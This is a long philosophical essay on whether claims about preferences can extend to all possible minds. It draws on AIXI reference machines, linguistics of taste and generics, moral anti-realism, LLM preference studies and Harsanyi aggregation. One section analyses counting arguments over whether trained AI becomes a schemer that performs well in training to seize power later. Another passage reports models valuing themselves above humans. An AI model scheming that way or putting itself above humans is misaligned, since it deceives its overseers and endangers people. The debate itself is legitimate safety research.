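Leike and Hutter show that we can take any weighting of this kind, shrink it to 0.1% of its size, and give the other 99.9% to a single environment. Suppose that this environment gives an agent the maximum reward forever if its first action is α, and nothing forever if its first action is β. Every agent that starts with α then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with β scores below 0.001. If we swap α and β, the scores reverse. By choosing the weighting, they can push AIXI's score as close as they like to the minimum, or make "do nothing" score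 as almost the most intelligent policy.

We can do the same with minds if their utilities have upper and lower limits. We could give 99.9% of the weight to a mind that prefers a beating to ice cream and share the rest among all the others. Every possible mind would still have some weight, but if that one mind's preference is strong enough, minds on average would prefer the beating.

Leike and Hutter call such reference machines unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. One attempt, from 2010, was to find a stable distribution over machines based on how likely each machine is to simulate each other machine, given the length of the interpreter. No such distribution exists. Another idea is to allow only machines that can translate to and from a standard one with short interpreters, but then somebody has to choose the standard.

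Requiring short interpreters also excludes fewer weightings than one might hope. Under one of Leike and Hutter's weightings, AIXI faces a threat of zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy, so it follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than a small threshold by doing so. With a threshold of 0.001, the distorted machine needs only ten extra bits to run the original. Running the distorted machine on the original takes more bits, because the interpreter has to describe the policy, but some policies have very short descriptions.

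Symmetry is perhaps the most appealing requirement. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) proposes it as a candidate for an inherently desirable property of a reference machine, while acknowledging that such properties are elusive. In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) allow negative rewards and show that some machines treat rewards and punishments alike. On those machines, an agent that ignores its rewards has an intelligence of exactly 0, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the environment with rewards and punishments swapped. Similarly, if a language gives every goal the same weight as its opposite, the average mind has no preference, as with the third language in the table.

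*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, an essay about weights on possible worlds, runs into a similar problem. Weights that represent total ignorance shouldn't contain any information, but weights based on simplicity contain information about which reference machine we used, and it is hard to say where that information came from. The essay leans towards treating the weights as how much one cares about each world, since people are allowed to care about arbitrary things. If weights on minds mean this too, a claim about the average mind is partly a statement of the speaker's own values.

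### The minds that actually arise

We could avoid choosing weights by hand if we counted only minds that exist or will exist. This gives substantive answers. For example, animals mostly avoid injury, and natural selection explains why.

Answers about the minds that evolved can be very different from answers about all possible minds. *Counting arguments in AI safety* considers every DNA sequence that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. It suggests that hardly any of these organisms would have legs, because most would be blobs of brain tissue or some other cognitive machinery. Yet many animals as clever as mice do have legs. The blobs may well be possible, but evolution either had no route to them or did not select for them. Similarly, if most intelligent animals turned out to enjoy company, that would be a fact about evolution rather than about possible minds.

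People choose how AI minds are made, so a count of existing minds partly reflects those choices. If a company ran a billion copies of one program, that program's goals could dominate the count even though the space of possible minds hadn't changed. We would also have to decide whether to count copies, designs or hours of activity.

An average over real cases may still be the more useful one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI. No other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but an agent that starts out knowing a good deal about Earth would drive better here. (Leike and Hutter later proved that *every* policy has this supposed virtue, because for any policy we can construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a given rival.)

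### Counting the goals of a trained AI

The choice of weights is central to a dispute about what AI systems will want. Carlsmith's report asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training to gain power later. He calls such an AI a schemer, and puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for AIs that are somewhat better than human, have coherent goals, understand their situation and were trained by ordinary methods.

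One of his reasons is a counting argument. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within each episode. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to score well, such as wanting the coins or wanting the reward itself. But a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all future time, because any of these goals might give it a reason to score well until it had more power. More goals are compatible with scheming, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

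Carlsmith calls this the *strict* counting argument and doubts that it works, because training may favour one class of models over another. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, it doesn't follow that a particular diner is eating Chinese food, since he might prefer Mexican. In another example, there are $2^{100}$ scheming goals for each non-scheming goal. If every step of training can halve the range of goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a large training run has far more steps than that. Carlsmith is more persuaded by a *hazy* version, which he admits is unprincipled. It holds that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it.

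Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A neural network is trained to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. A function that fits all the examples can give any of 19,999 possible sums as its answer to each remaining problem. Almost all such functions get nearly every new problem wrong, so counting them would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition. In fact, networks trained this way do generalise to new problems.

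Training can also find the bad solutions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on examples outside the training set, and found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but did about as well as chance on new data. Many of these were close to the network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new cases right.

Belrose and Pope criticise the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give each possibility equal probability when we have no reason to favour one. If we applied it to every angle at which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to land on their corners quite often. Some philosophers would restrict the rule to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. Belrose and Pope answer that an AI's goals aren't fundamental, because we talk of goals to summarise patterns in its behaviour. So even someone who accepts equal weights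 has to decide whether to apply them to goals or to behaviours.

They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their criticism of counting can't establish this, because an argument that provides no evidence for scheming doesn't provide evidence against it either, so they also rely on claims about training. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

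The parody also depends on what we count. Evan Hubinger, who has defended a version of the counting argument, is among those who point out that more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complex one, because a simple function leaves many of a network's parameters free. If we count parameter settings instead of functions, we should expect networks to generalise. This seems to answer the parody, but it doesn't show that most of the settings that do well in training produce schemers.

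Simplicity arguments conflict in a similar way. Carlsmith accepts that a schemer could have a simpler goal, because training could arrive at any of many such goals, but he thinks the advantage is tiny. He estimates that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity. A schemer's extra reasoning about how to behave in training might use a thousandth of its computation, so he guesses that this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses simplicity to argue against hidden goals in a proposed AI that would explain the world without acting in it. If specifying an agent added ten bits to a theory, the theory's prior probability would fall by a factor of 1,024. Carlsmith compares the goals of models that already have goals, while the 2025 paper compares theories that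 include an agent with theories that don't.

In comments written after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, readers of Belrose and Pope's essay were still debating what counting contributes. One argued that counting and simplicity are two ways of describing the same thing, because a short specification leaves more bits free to vary. A critic replied with the example of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost all guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. We therefore learn very little from counting possibilities when some are much more probable than others. A third commenter agreed that one always needs a measure over the possibilities, but said that under every reasonable measure he could define, AIs would still care about something other than human values.

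The critic's best evidence was an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). They trained an AI on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right rather than seek the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training episodes fixed this, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new episodes. The other side answered that a system clever enough to scheme would do well in training whatever it wanted, whereas this one would not.

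Gyges traces the dispute to Yudkowsky's essay on the space of minds, and sees the same counting argument behind *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Gyges compares it to the creationist argument that proteins can't have evolved because almost no random sequence of amino acids works. Evolution builds new proteins from old ones. For example, the proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and human data. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, another reply to the book, criticises the book's claim about alien preferences as not rooted in evidence. Gyges accepts that an AI could have goals hostile to humans. Starting from human data doesn't rule that out, since the data include many bad human goals.

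A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* defended the argument by saying that, although we may not know the right measure, human-friendly goals are rare on almost any measure unless somebody builds in a lot of specific information. The author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments and is open to the same objections, since "almost any measure" requires a way to weigh measures. The commenter still has a point, because any detailed goal will be rare on most weightings people would think of without that goal in mind. But this applies equally to detailed goals that nobody worries about, and training is a way of building in specific information. The commenter agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the odds.

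The question is therefore an empirical one about the minds that training produces. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes how arguments that scheming is possible in principle have motivated studies of whether current systems are able and inclined to scheme. Counting systems by their preferences is also hard, because we first have to know what each system wants. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to advance its goals by telling them so.

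## How ordinary claims about preferences are limited to a group

People talk about preferences all the time without choosing weights for every possible mind. A short LessWrong exchange under *A Sketch of an Anti-Realist Metaethics*, a post by a user named Jack, suggests how. Jack thinks people project their preferences onto the world and mistake them for facts about it. He distinguishes reporting a preference ("I prefer chocolate to vanilla") from expressing one ("Mmmm chocolate!"), and thinks moral statements express preferences. Because agents can differ in the preferences they project, he agrees with Yudkowsky that no argument compels every mind.

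One reader who liked the post asked whether he could still call chocolate ice cream "more delicious" than a beating from gorillas armed with tire irons, or should say only that he would prefer the ice cream. His own answer was that we shouldn't let words confuse us. Not all possible minds have this preference, he said, but enough human minds do that calling the ice cream "more delicious" has a reasonable meaning. He compared this to calling someone one person even though the molecules in her body keep changing.

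Another reader replied that "delicious" gives more information than "I would prefer", because it identifies the kind of reason behind the preference and so helps us predict how the preference will change. Hunger would strengthen it, a full stomach would weaken it, and being force-fed nothing but chocolate ice cream for long enough might even reverse it.

The first reader said he was asking whether the sentence implies that all possible minds find ice cream more delicious than the beating, "For that would be untrue!" He hadn't meant to change the reason for the preference. He doubted that such sentences have the wide meaning assumed by error theorists, who hold that a whole class of ordinary statements, usually moral ones, is false because they presuppose something that doesn't exist. The other reader thought that people who talk about preferences mean their own by default, or possibly the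 aggregate preferences of their peer group. He thought this was partly because there is little or nothing to say about the aggregate preferences of all possible minds.

That last reason probably doesn't explain how the habit arose, because people called food delicious long before anyone thought about the space of possible minds. More likely, speakers limit claims about preferences in the same ways they limit other general claims, and linguists have studied several of those ways.

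### Who counts as "everyone"

When a teacher counts heads on a school bus and says "Everyone is here", she means every pupil on the trip. Linguists call this set of pupils the domain of "everyone", and they call the way context narrows it *quantifier domain restriction*.

When someone says "Everyone prefers ice cream to a beating", the domain is usually people, or just the people at the table. The reversed planner is then no more a counterexample than the prime minister is. But the claim is still universal within its domain, so one person at the table who would rather take the beating makes it false.

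The group a claim covers can shift during a conversation. Suppose a philosopher asks, "What about a machine that enjoys beatings?" The question can make an earlier remark about what everyone prefers look false. The speaker can answer that she meant people. This is a fair clarification if her point only concerned people, such as when she was choosing a dessert for guests. It is a retreat if she had offered the remark as a reason to expect that a new kind of AI would avoid beatings. We can therefore find out how wide a claim is by looking at what the speaker uses it to support.

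### Generic sentences

Many everyday claims contain no word like "everyone". "People like ice cream" is a generic sentence, which generalises about a kind of thing without giving a quantity. Generic sentences can be true despite exceptions, as "Dogs have four legs" is true although some dogs have three.

Generic claims don't simply mean "most", either. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie notes that people accept "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" although very few mosquitoes carry it, and reject "Books are paperbacks" although most books are. Theories of generics disagree about why, but what is characteristic of the kind seems to matter for sentences like the one about dogs.

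"People prefer ice cream to beatings" is therefore still true if the occasional person prefers the beating, but we can't set aside exceptions to "Minds prefer ice cream to beatings" in the same way. We treat a three-legged dog as an exception because dogs normally grow four legs, and an injury or a disorder explains the missing one. The reversed planner isn't defective in any similar sense, because its planning works perfectly and no standard process of development was supposed to give it the opposite preferences.

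Generics may also lead listeners to take limited claims as broader than they are. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010) gave people generic sentences about imaginary animals. People accepted the sentences even when a modest share of the animals had the property, but people who were told only the sentence inferred that nearly all of them did. So a speaker could say "people want X" on moderate evidence, and a listener could conclude that nearly everyone does.

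### Words such as "tasty" and "fun"

"Ice cream is delicious" doesn't mention any minds. Lasersohn (2005), in *Context Dependence, Disagreement, and Predicates of Personal Taste*, asks whose taste such sentences are about, and starts with the simplest answer, that "tasty" means "tasty for me". Suppose John says "The chili is tasty" and Mary replies "No, the chili is not tasty". On this analysis, John has said that he likes the chili and Mary that she doesn't, so they don't disagree. Mary's reply should then sound as strange as if John had said "I'm a doctor" and she had replied "No, I'm not a doctor", but it doesn't.

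Perhaps John and Mary are talking about a group that includes them both. Suppose they are on a roller coaster, John says "This is fun", and Mary says it isn't. If something is fun for a group only when every member enjoys it, Mary's dislike is enough to refute John. Now suppose Mary first says "This is not fun" and John answers "Oh, yes it is!" His reply sounds normal, but this analysis makes it irrational, because Mary knows whether she is enjoying herself.

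If only most members of the group had to enjoy the ride, John and Mary would be arguing about majority opinion. But as Lasersohn points out, John couldn't convince Mary that the ride is fun by showing her survey results. The same objection applies to treating "Roller coasters are fun" as a generic about what people characteristically enjoy, because Mary could accept the generic and still insist that roller coasters aren't fun.

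Another proposal is that something is fun if at least one individual finds it fun. This is far too weak, since Mary can sincerely say that the ride isn't fun while knowing that other people love it. Including all possible minds would make the proposal weaker still. Almost anything is presumably enjoyed by some possible mind, so beatings would count as fun too.

Lasersohn concludes that John asserts and Mary denies the same claim, that the chili is tasty, but that the claim's truth is relative to a person. Similarly, "It is raining" can be true at noon and false at one o'clock without changing its meaning. John and Mary therefore contradict each other even though each is right relative to their own tastes.

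This is a problem for the LessWrong reader if he thought that "delicious" *means* "delicious to my peer group". He may have meant only that speakers normally take their peers' tastes for granted, which is close to the philosopher Dan López de Sa's proposal that people who discuss taste presuppose that they are alike in the relevant ways. If John and Mary do have similar tastes, at most one of them can be right about the chili, so they really disagree. If they find out that their tastes differ, the presupposition fails and it becomes natural to say "Well, *I* like it". *Disagreement about Taste* discusses this proposal and defends the view that context helps to determine what such sentences assert. It grants that some impression of disagreement remains even once people understand how the words work.

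Conversations with the reversed planner would presumably fail at this point, because we have no reason to presuppose that it shares our tastes. Telling it "No, beatings aren't fun" would therefore be a poor way to resolve a disagreement.

Sassoon's account in *Restricted Quantification over Tastes* is closer to the teacher's "everyone". Sassoon treats "tasty" as a vague word that we could make precise in different ways. "The cake is tasty" is true if the cake counts as tasty under every precise meaning the context allows. Speakers can restrict these meanings differently, so Mary can deny John's statement without challenging his opinion.

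None of these accounts treats tastiness as an objective property of food. MacFarlane (2006) argues in *Relativism and Disagreement* that if it were one, most of us would have to be taste-blind, much as some people are colour-blind, because people disagree so much about what is tasty. That doesn't fit how we think and talk about food. On MacFarlane's form of relativism, whether a statement about taste is true depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing it, who may not be the person who made it. A creature that enjoys beatings could therefore correctly reject our remark about ice cream by its own tastes, even though we correctly accept it by ours.

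MacFarlane also argues that people call food tasty or not according to whether they like it, which would be a very unreliable way to detect an objective property. Davies replies that speakers don't always follow this rule. He describes a context in which they use "not tasty" differently and argues that the objective reading is still viable there. Even if he is right, objective tastiness would be a fact about the food, so a mind could know that ice cream is objectively delicious and still prefer a beating.

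The table applies these readings to "Ice cream is more delicious than a beating".

| Reading | What has to be the case | Would a mind that prefers the beating make it false? |
|---|---|---|
| For the speaker | The speaker finds ice cream more delicious | Only if that mind is the speaker |
| For everyone in a group | Every member does | Only if it belongs to the group |
| Generic about people | People characteristically do | No |
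| For at least one individual | Somebody does | No |
| Relative to a judge | Whoever serves as judge does | Only if that mind is the judge |
| For all possible minds | Every possible mind does | Yes |

Only the last reading gives the sentence the wide meaning that worried the LessWrong reader, and none of the linguistic evidence supports it.

### Whether moral claims reach further

Lasersohn deliberately leaves open whether "good" and "beautiful" work like "tasty". Many philosophers think that moral words don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* divides the opponents of moral realism into three groups:

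- Noncognitivists think moral judgments don't state facts at all. If "Stealing is wrong" resembles "Mmmm chocolate!", it has no reference population.
- Error theorists think moral judgments do try to state facts, but that the facts don't exist.
- Non-objectivists think the facts exist but depend on minds in some way. For example, "Stealing is wrong" might mean "I disapprove of stealing".

According to the encyclopedia, non-objectivism should not be confused with relativism, the view that the truth of a moral claim can vary between people or groups. Suppose an act is wrong if some ideally informed observer would disapprove of it. Wrongness would then depend on a mind but would be the same for everybody.

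The best-known error theorist is the Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argues that when people make ordinary moral judgments, they claim an authority that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. If torture is wrong in this sense, a person has to avoid it even if doing so serves none of his aims. Mackie thought nothing in the world could have this authority, because facts that by themselves settled what anyone who knew them should do would be very strange. He also thought differences in ways of life explain moral disagreement better than differences in how clearly societies see moral facts.

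The LessWrong reader was therefore a little unfair to error theorists. Mackie thought moral judgments are meant to *bind* every agent, which is different from saying that every agent *has* some preference. Someone can believe that torture is wrong for all minds while knowing that Caligula enjoys it. They can also accept an error theory about morality without accepting one about claims about ice cream.

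The strongest evidence for Mackie's reading is how people argue with outsiders. Suppose a traveller condemns a society for burning its captives, and then learns that everyone there approves. She'll think they are all wrong, not that she and they were discussing different things. People also don't think their own preferences determine what is moral. Jack says that causing suffering wouldn't become moral if he came to feel good about it and thought he should do it, although "Sadist Jack" might think it had. He admits that this judgement might be unusual and says someone should test it.

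A commenter on his post replied by using "moral1" for the commenter's own actual preferences and "moral2" for the same preferences plus a liking for murder. When the commenter asks what would be moral if he liked murder, he is still asking about moral1, so the answer stays the same. Similarly, if "moral" means "maximises paperclips", melting two tons of paperclips is immoral whoever asks. People can therefore use a word defined by one group's actual preferences to judge every outsider and every imaginary case, without implying that the outsiders share those preferences. If "moral" works like this, the example of Sadist Jack doesn't show that moral claims have any authority beyond the group.

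Jack objected that most people wouldn't recognise this as what they mean by "moral". People seem to agree about the meaning of the word and disagree about which acts it applies to. The commenter thought they often disagree about both. Jack's objection seems stronger. If the traveller means "against my values" and her hosts mean "against ours", they are talking past each other, like John and Mary with their claims about being doctors, but the argument wouldn't feel that way to either side.

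But relativists can also point to outsiders, if the outsiders are strange enough. In "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975), Gilbert Harman imagines intelligent beings from outer space who have no concern for human life. If they attacked us, we would fight them and regard them as terrible enemies. Harman thinks it would be odd to add that they *ought* not to attack, because nothing they care about gives them a reason to stop. In his view, judgements about what someone morally ought to do apply only to people who share certain commitments with the speaker.

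Sarkissian, Park and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011). They described acts such as stabbing a passer-by to test a knife's sharpness, and asked students to imagine that a classmate judged the act wrong and a second person judged it permissible. Students agreed most strongly that at least one of the two had to be mistaken when the second person came from their own culture. They agreed less when he came from an isolated warrior society, and least when he was an extraterrestrial whose main goal was to create more equilateral pentagons.

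Some students may have doubted that the alien meant the same thing by "permissible". And what people say about disagreement isn't always a good guide to what their words mean. Still, if moral claims were clearly meant to apply to every possible mind, it would be surprising for people to become so much more tolerant when the other mind is an alien that makes pentagons. Ordinary moral claims probably cover foreigners, as the example of the traveller suggests, but it may be indeterminate whether they cover minds nobody has ever had to argue with. Kantians who think reason leads every agent to the same values could read moral claims as covering every possible mind and still consider them true, but everyone else has some reason to prefer a narrower reading.

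### Why a limited claim can be informative

A claim limited to humans can still be informative, because human preferences have shared causes, such as genes, a nervous system and problems that every society has to solve.

Suppose biologists discover a species and think it equally likely that 99% of its members prefer sweet food to bitter or that only 1% do. They test one animal, and it prefers sweet food. The probability of the first hypothesis rises from 50% to 99%, and the probability that the next animal will prefer sweet food is about 98%. If they then find an unrelated species and start with the same two hypotheses, the probability that one of its members will prefer sweet food is still 50%. The first animal was informative about its own species because the biologists assumed that some common cause makes its members alike. Human judgments lack independence for the same reason, so human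 agreement is weak evidence about what reason requires of every mind.

We can also use the causes of a shared preference to predict when it might fail. One commenter on Jack's post said that people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, keep their moral beliefs and their ability to reason about morality but lose the motivation that usually comes with them. If so, even a very widespread human motive depends on a particular part of the brain, and a mind without anything similar might never have it.

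In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), the anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues searched over 600,000 words of ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting other people's property. They found 962 judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of others.

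This is strong evidence that societies rarely condemn these behaviours as such. Many records didn't mention some of the seven, however, so the study doesn't show that all 60 societies praise all of them. It also relied on what ethnographers chose to write down about a society's morals, which may differ from what its individual members want. And a society can approve of both loyalty to relatives and fair division without settling what to do when they conflict.

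Awad, Dsouza and colleagues asked about conflicts directly in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors to a website saw a self-driving car with failed brakes and chose between two possible crashes with different victims. The researchers varied nine features, including the number of people at risk, their age and whether they were crossing legally. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

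The three strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Other things equal, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than old ones. But when the researchers grouped 130 countries by their choices, they found three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan and several Muslim countries, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which included much of Latin America. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

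"Humans prefer to spare the young" may therefore be a reasonable generic, but people differ greatly in how much else they would give up to do so. The participants also weren't a representative sample, since they chose to visit the site and many of those who gave their details were young men. We also don't know whether they would act on these choices in a real crash. Together, the two studies support the limited claim that humans tend to share some broad values but agree much less about how to trade them off.

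### Whether language models belong to the group

Language models don't share our genes or nervous systems, but they learn from text that people wrote. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether these models have anything like preferences. They repeatedly asked models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer, drawing from a set of 500 descriptions, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. Larger models gave more coherent answers, with fewer preference cycles of the kind that Gustafsson's dean could exploit.

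The fitted utilities of different models also became more similar as the models became more capable. A shared origin explains this more simply than the idea that intelligent minds converge on the same values, because the models' developers trained them on overlapping text and used similar methods to shape their answers.

Other researchers doubt that such tests measure stable preferences. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked models about cultural values and had them compare and rate versions of a cover letter. When they changed only how they presented the tasks, the models' answers often shifted more than people's answers differ between cultures.

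The usual method forces a model to choose between two options. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies preferences about films, explains that training teaches models to answer open questions about values evasively, and that a forced choice avoids this. The paper uses the choices to rank the films with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each film a strength $s$ and sets the probability of choosing film $i$ over film $j$ at $s_i/(s_i + s_j)$. With strengths of 3 and 1, for example, a model picks the first film three quarters of the time. This handles random noise well, but it can't distinguish a preference from a consistent response to something irrelevant in the question, so the paper also calls for rigorous checks of stability.

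A forced choice also hides indifference and what Thornley calls preferential gaps. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, reports an earlier check in which five of six free-text answers by GPT-4 favoured neither side. The evidence it reviews is mixed. One group found that models' survey answers were close to random once corrected for the order and labelling of the options. Another found that cultural effects were stronger without forced choices, and a third found that models answered fairly consistently in both formats.

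Researchers usually control for order effects by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. But a model that always picks whichever option comes first will choose each option half the time, so the average makes it look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) calls this position lock. In a small test with eight questions of taste, such as which melody is better, Anthropic's model Opus showed almost no overall preference, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was indifferent or locked to a position.

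The same researchers translated 18 moral dilemmas into English and gave them to eight models again. The models' average choices shifted by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each model reversed its choice on two to six dilemmas. But some comparisons between models stayed the same, such as which of two Anthropic models had the less extreme profile.

These problems weaken a claim such as "this model prefers X to Y" more than they weaken the finding that models are becoming alike. Random errors would normally make two models look less similar, so they are a poor explanation for growing similarity. But a shared bias could explain it. If developers all reward the same sorts of answers, more capable models might just be better at giving them. The models Mazeika and colleagues tested are also far behind today's, so we can't assume the trend has continued.

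Whether a language model belongs to the human peer group seems to depend on the claim. If you ask a model to choose between ice cream and a beating, it will probably choose ice cream, because people have written a great deal about pain and dessert. But it has no stomach, so we can't predict how its preference would change from hunger, as the LessWrong reader did for ours. The model's answer matches ours but doesn't have all of the same causes, so the two could differ in situations that people rarely write about.

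Models and humans may already differ in their preferences about survival, since Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued themselves above humans. A model trained on human text may be a reasonable, if unreliable, member of the group for claims about what people say they value, but there is little reason to include it for claims that depend on having a body or being human.

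## What adding up preferences requires

An aggregate claim, such as "People on the whole prefer X to Y", requires a list of members, a weight for each, a rule for combining their preferences and usually a common scale for measuring them. Friends choosing a restaurant can leave these vague, since they know who is coming and roughly how much each person cares. The set of all possible minds comes with no weights, scale or rule, and it is unclear whether most of its members should count at all.

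### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for combining preferences by adding them is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). As Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, it concerns a finite group with a fixed membership, and it makes three assumptions:

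- Each member's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- The group respects unanimity. If every member likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, so does the group. If at least one of them also strictly prefers P, the group strictly prefers P.

It follows that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, with positive weights:

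$$U = \lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2 + \dots + \lambda_n u_n$$

(Harsanyi's own proof contained an error, but Oesterheld notes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that others have since given correct ones.)

A group of two shows why the assumptions lead to a sum. Outcome A gives Ada a utility of 1 and Ben 0, outcome B gives Ada 0 and Ben 1, and outcome C gives each of them 0.5. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected utility of 0.5 for both, so both are indifferent between the toss and C. By unanimity, the group must be indifferent too. Since the group also maximises expected utility, its utility for C must be halfway between its utilities for A and B. The same reasoning applies to every other lottery, and only a weighted sum satisfies all of these requirements.

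But the group can choose any positive weights. If it assigns 3 to A and 1 to B, it must assign 2 to C, and Ada's preferences then count three times as much as Ben's. Swapping the values of A and B makes Ben's count three times as much as hers. Both choices satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions. The theorem also takes as given a group that somebody has already chosen, and if a third person joins, the sum changes.

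The theorem is almost uninformative when applied to minds in general, because it links a group's preferences to its members' through unanimity. For any two different lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, some utility function favours the first, and the reverse of that function favours the second. So if every utility function is represented in a group, its members never agree that one lottery is better than another, and any group ranking of the lotteries is consistent with unanimity.

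The assumptions are also open to dispute for ordinary groups. Someone who cares about equality may prefer C to the coin toss, since the toss always leaves either Ada or Ben with nothing. Greaves mentions that people who think equality is valuable in itself have a principled reason to reject this form of unanimity. Others doubt that a group must maximise expected utility. They might think tossing a coin between A and B is fairer than picking A, even if A and B are equally good.

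Another difficulty is that the theorem assumes everyone assigns the same probabilities. Consider the two minds that watched someone draw balls from a barrel and put the probability of red at 5/7 and 2/7. Suppose they can bet one unit of some resource, with the first mind winning if the next ball is red and the second winning otherwise. Each thinks it has a 5/7 chance of winning, so both favour the bet, and by unanimity the group should too. But the bet only moves a unit from one mind to the other, and both favour it only because they assign different probabilities to red. John Broome and others have shown that when coherent people assign different probabilities, a group in general can't both respect unanimity and be coherent itself. Minds with different priors will often face this problem.

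Harsanyi had a separate argument that suggests equal weights. He imagined an observer who doesn't know which member of society he will be and thinks he is equally likely to be any of them. Such an observer would maximise average utility. The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone in this position would instead try to make the worst outcome as good as possible. Harsanyi's setup fails if the number of possible minds is countably infinite, because the observer can't have an equal chance of being each of them.

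### Putting utilities on one scale

Even equal weights are meaningless without a common scale, because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary. Oesterheld points out that choosing a scale for each member therefore amounts to choosing the weights.

An obvious approach is *range normalisation*, also called the zero-one rule, which gives each member's worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. Another is to divide each member's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. Suppose one member has utilities (1, 0, 0, 0) for outcomes A, B, C and D, and another has (0, 1, 1, 0). Both already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged, and A, B and C tie with a total of 1 each. But the first member's standard deviation is about 0.43 and the second's is 0.5. Dividing by these puts A first, with a total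 of about 2.31 against 2 each for B and C.

The table adds two more methods, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli mentioned while arguing that range normalisation is arbitrary.

| What the method makes equal for both agents | Total for A | Total for B and for C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1 | 1 | A, B and C tie |
| Standard deviation | 2.31 | 2 | A wins |
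| Best minus average (Sepielli) | 1.33 | 2 | B and C win |
| Average minus worst (Sen) | 4 | 2 | A wins |

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, judge such methods by a principle of equal say, which holds that the scale shouldn't favour some members over others. They reject the last two methods because these treat a utility function and its mirror image differently. For example, if we equalise the gap between best and average, the reversal of (1, 0, 0, 0) gets three times the influence of the original. The planner and its reversal would then not cancel, and the group would side with the reversed planner for no good reason.

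They tentatively prefer to equalise the variance, which also equalises the standard deviation. The case against range normalisation is that it can give some agents much more influence than others in practice. Oesterheld describes one agent that cares enormously about a single state which is hardly ever attainable, and another that divides all states into good and bad. If both scales run from 0 to 1, most available actions change the first agent's utility only slightly and the second's by a lot, so the second agent's preferences usually decide the outcome.

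But the standard deviation depends on how we divide the world into outcomes. In the example with four outcomes, suppose we split A into two versions that differ only in some detail neither agent cares about. The utilities become (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1, 0), which have the same standard deviation, so A now ties with B and C. If we split A into three versions, it loses by 2 to 2.12. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares five methods and finds that only range normalisation is unaffected by such duplication. The post adds that this matters less if we have a measure over the outcomes. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord use a decision-maker's prior probabilities as that measure. An average over possible minds would therefore need weights on outcomes as well as on minds, and different minds have different priors.

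If we try to avoid the problem by considering only the options currently on offer, the group's preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three members rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB. When only two options are on offer, range normalisation gives each member one unit of influence, so the group follows the majority. It chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each time by two to one.

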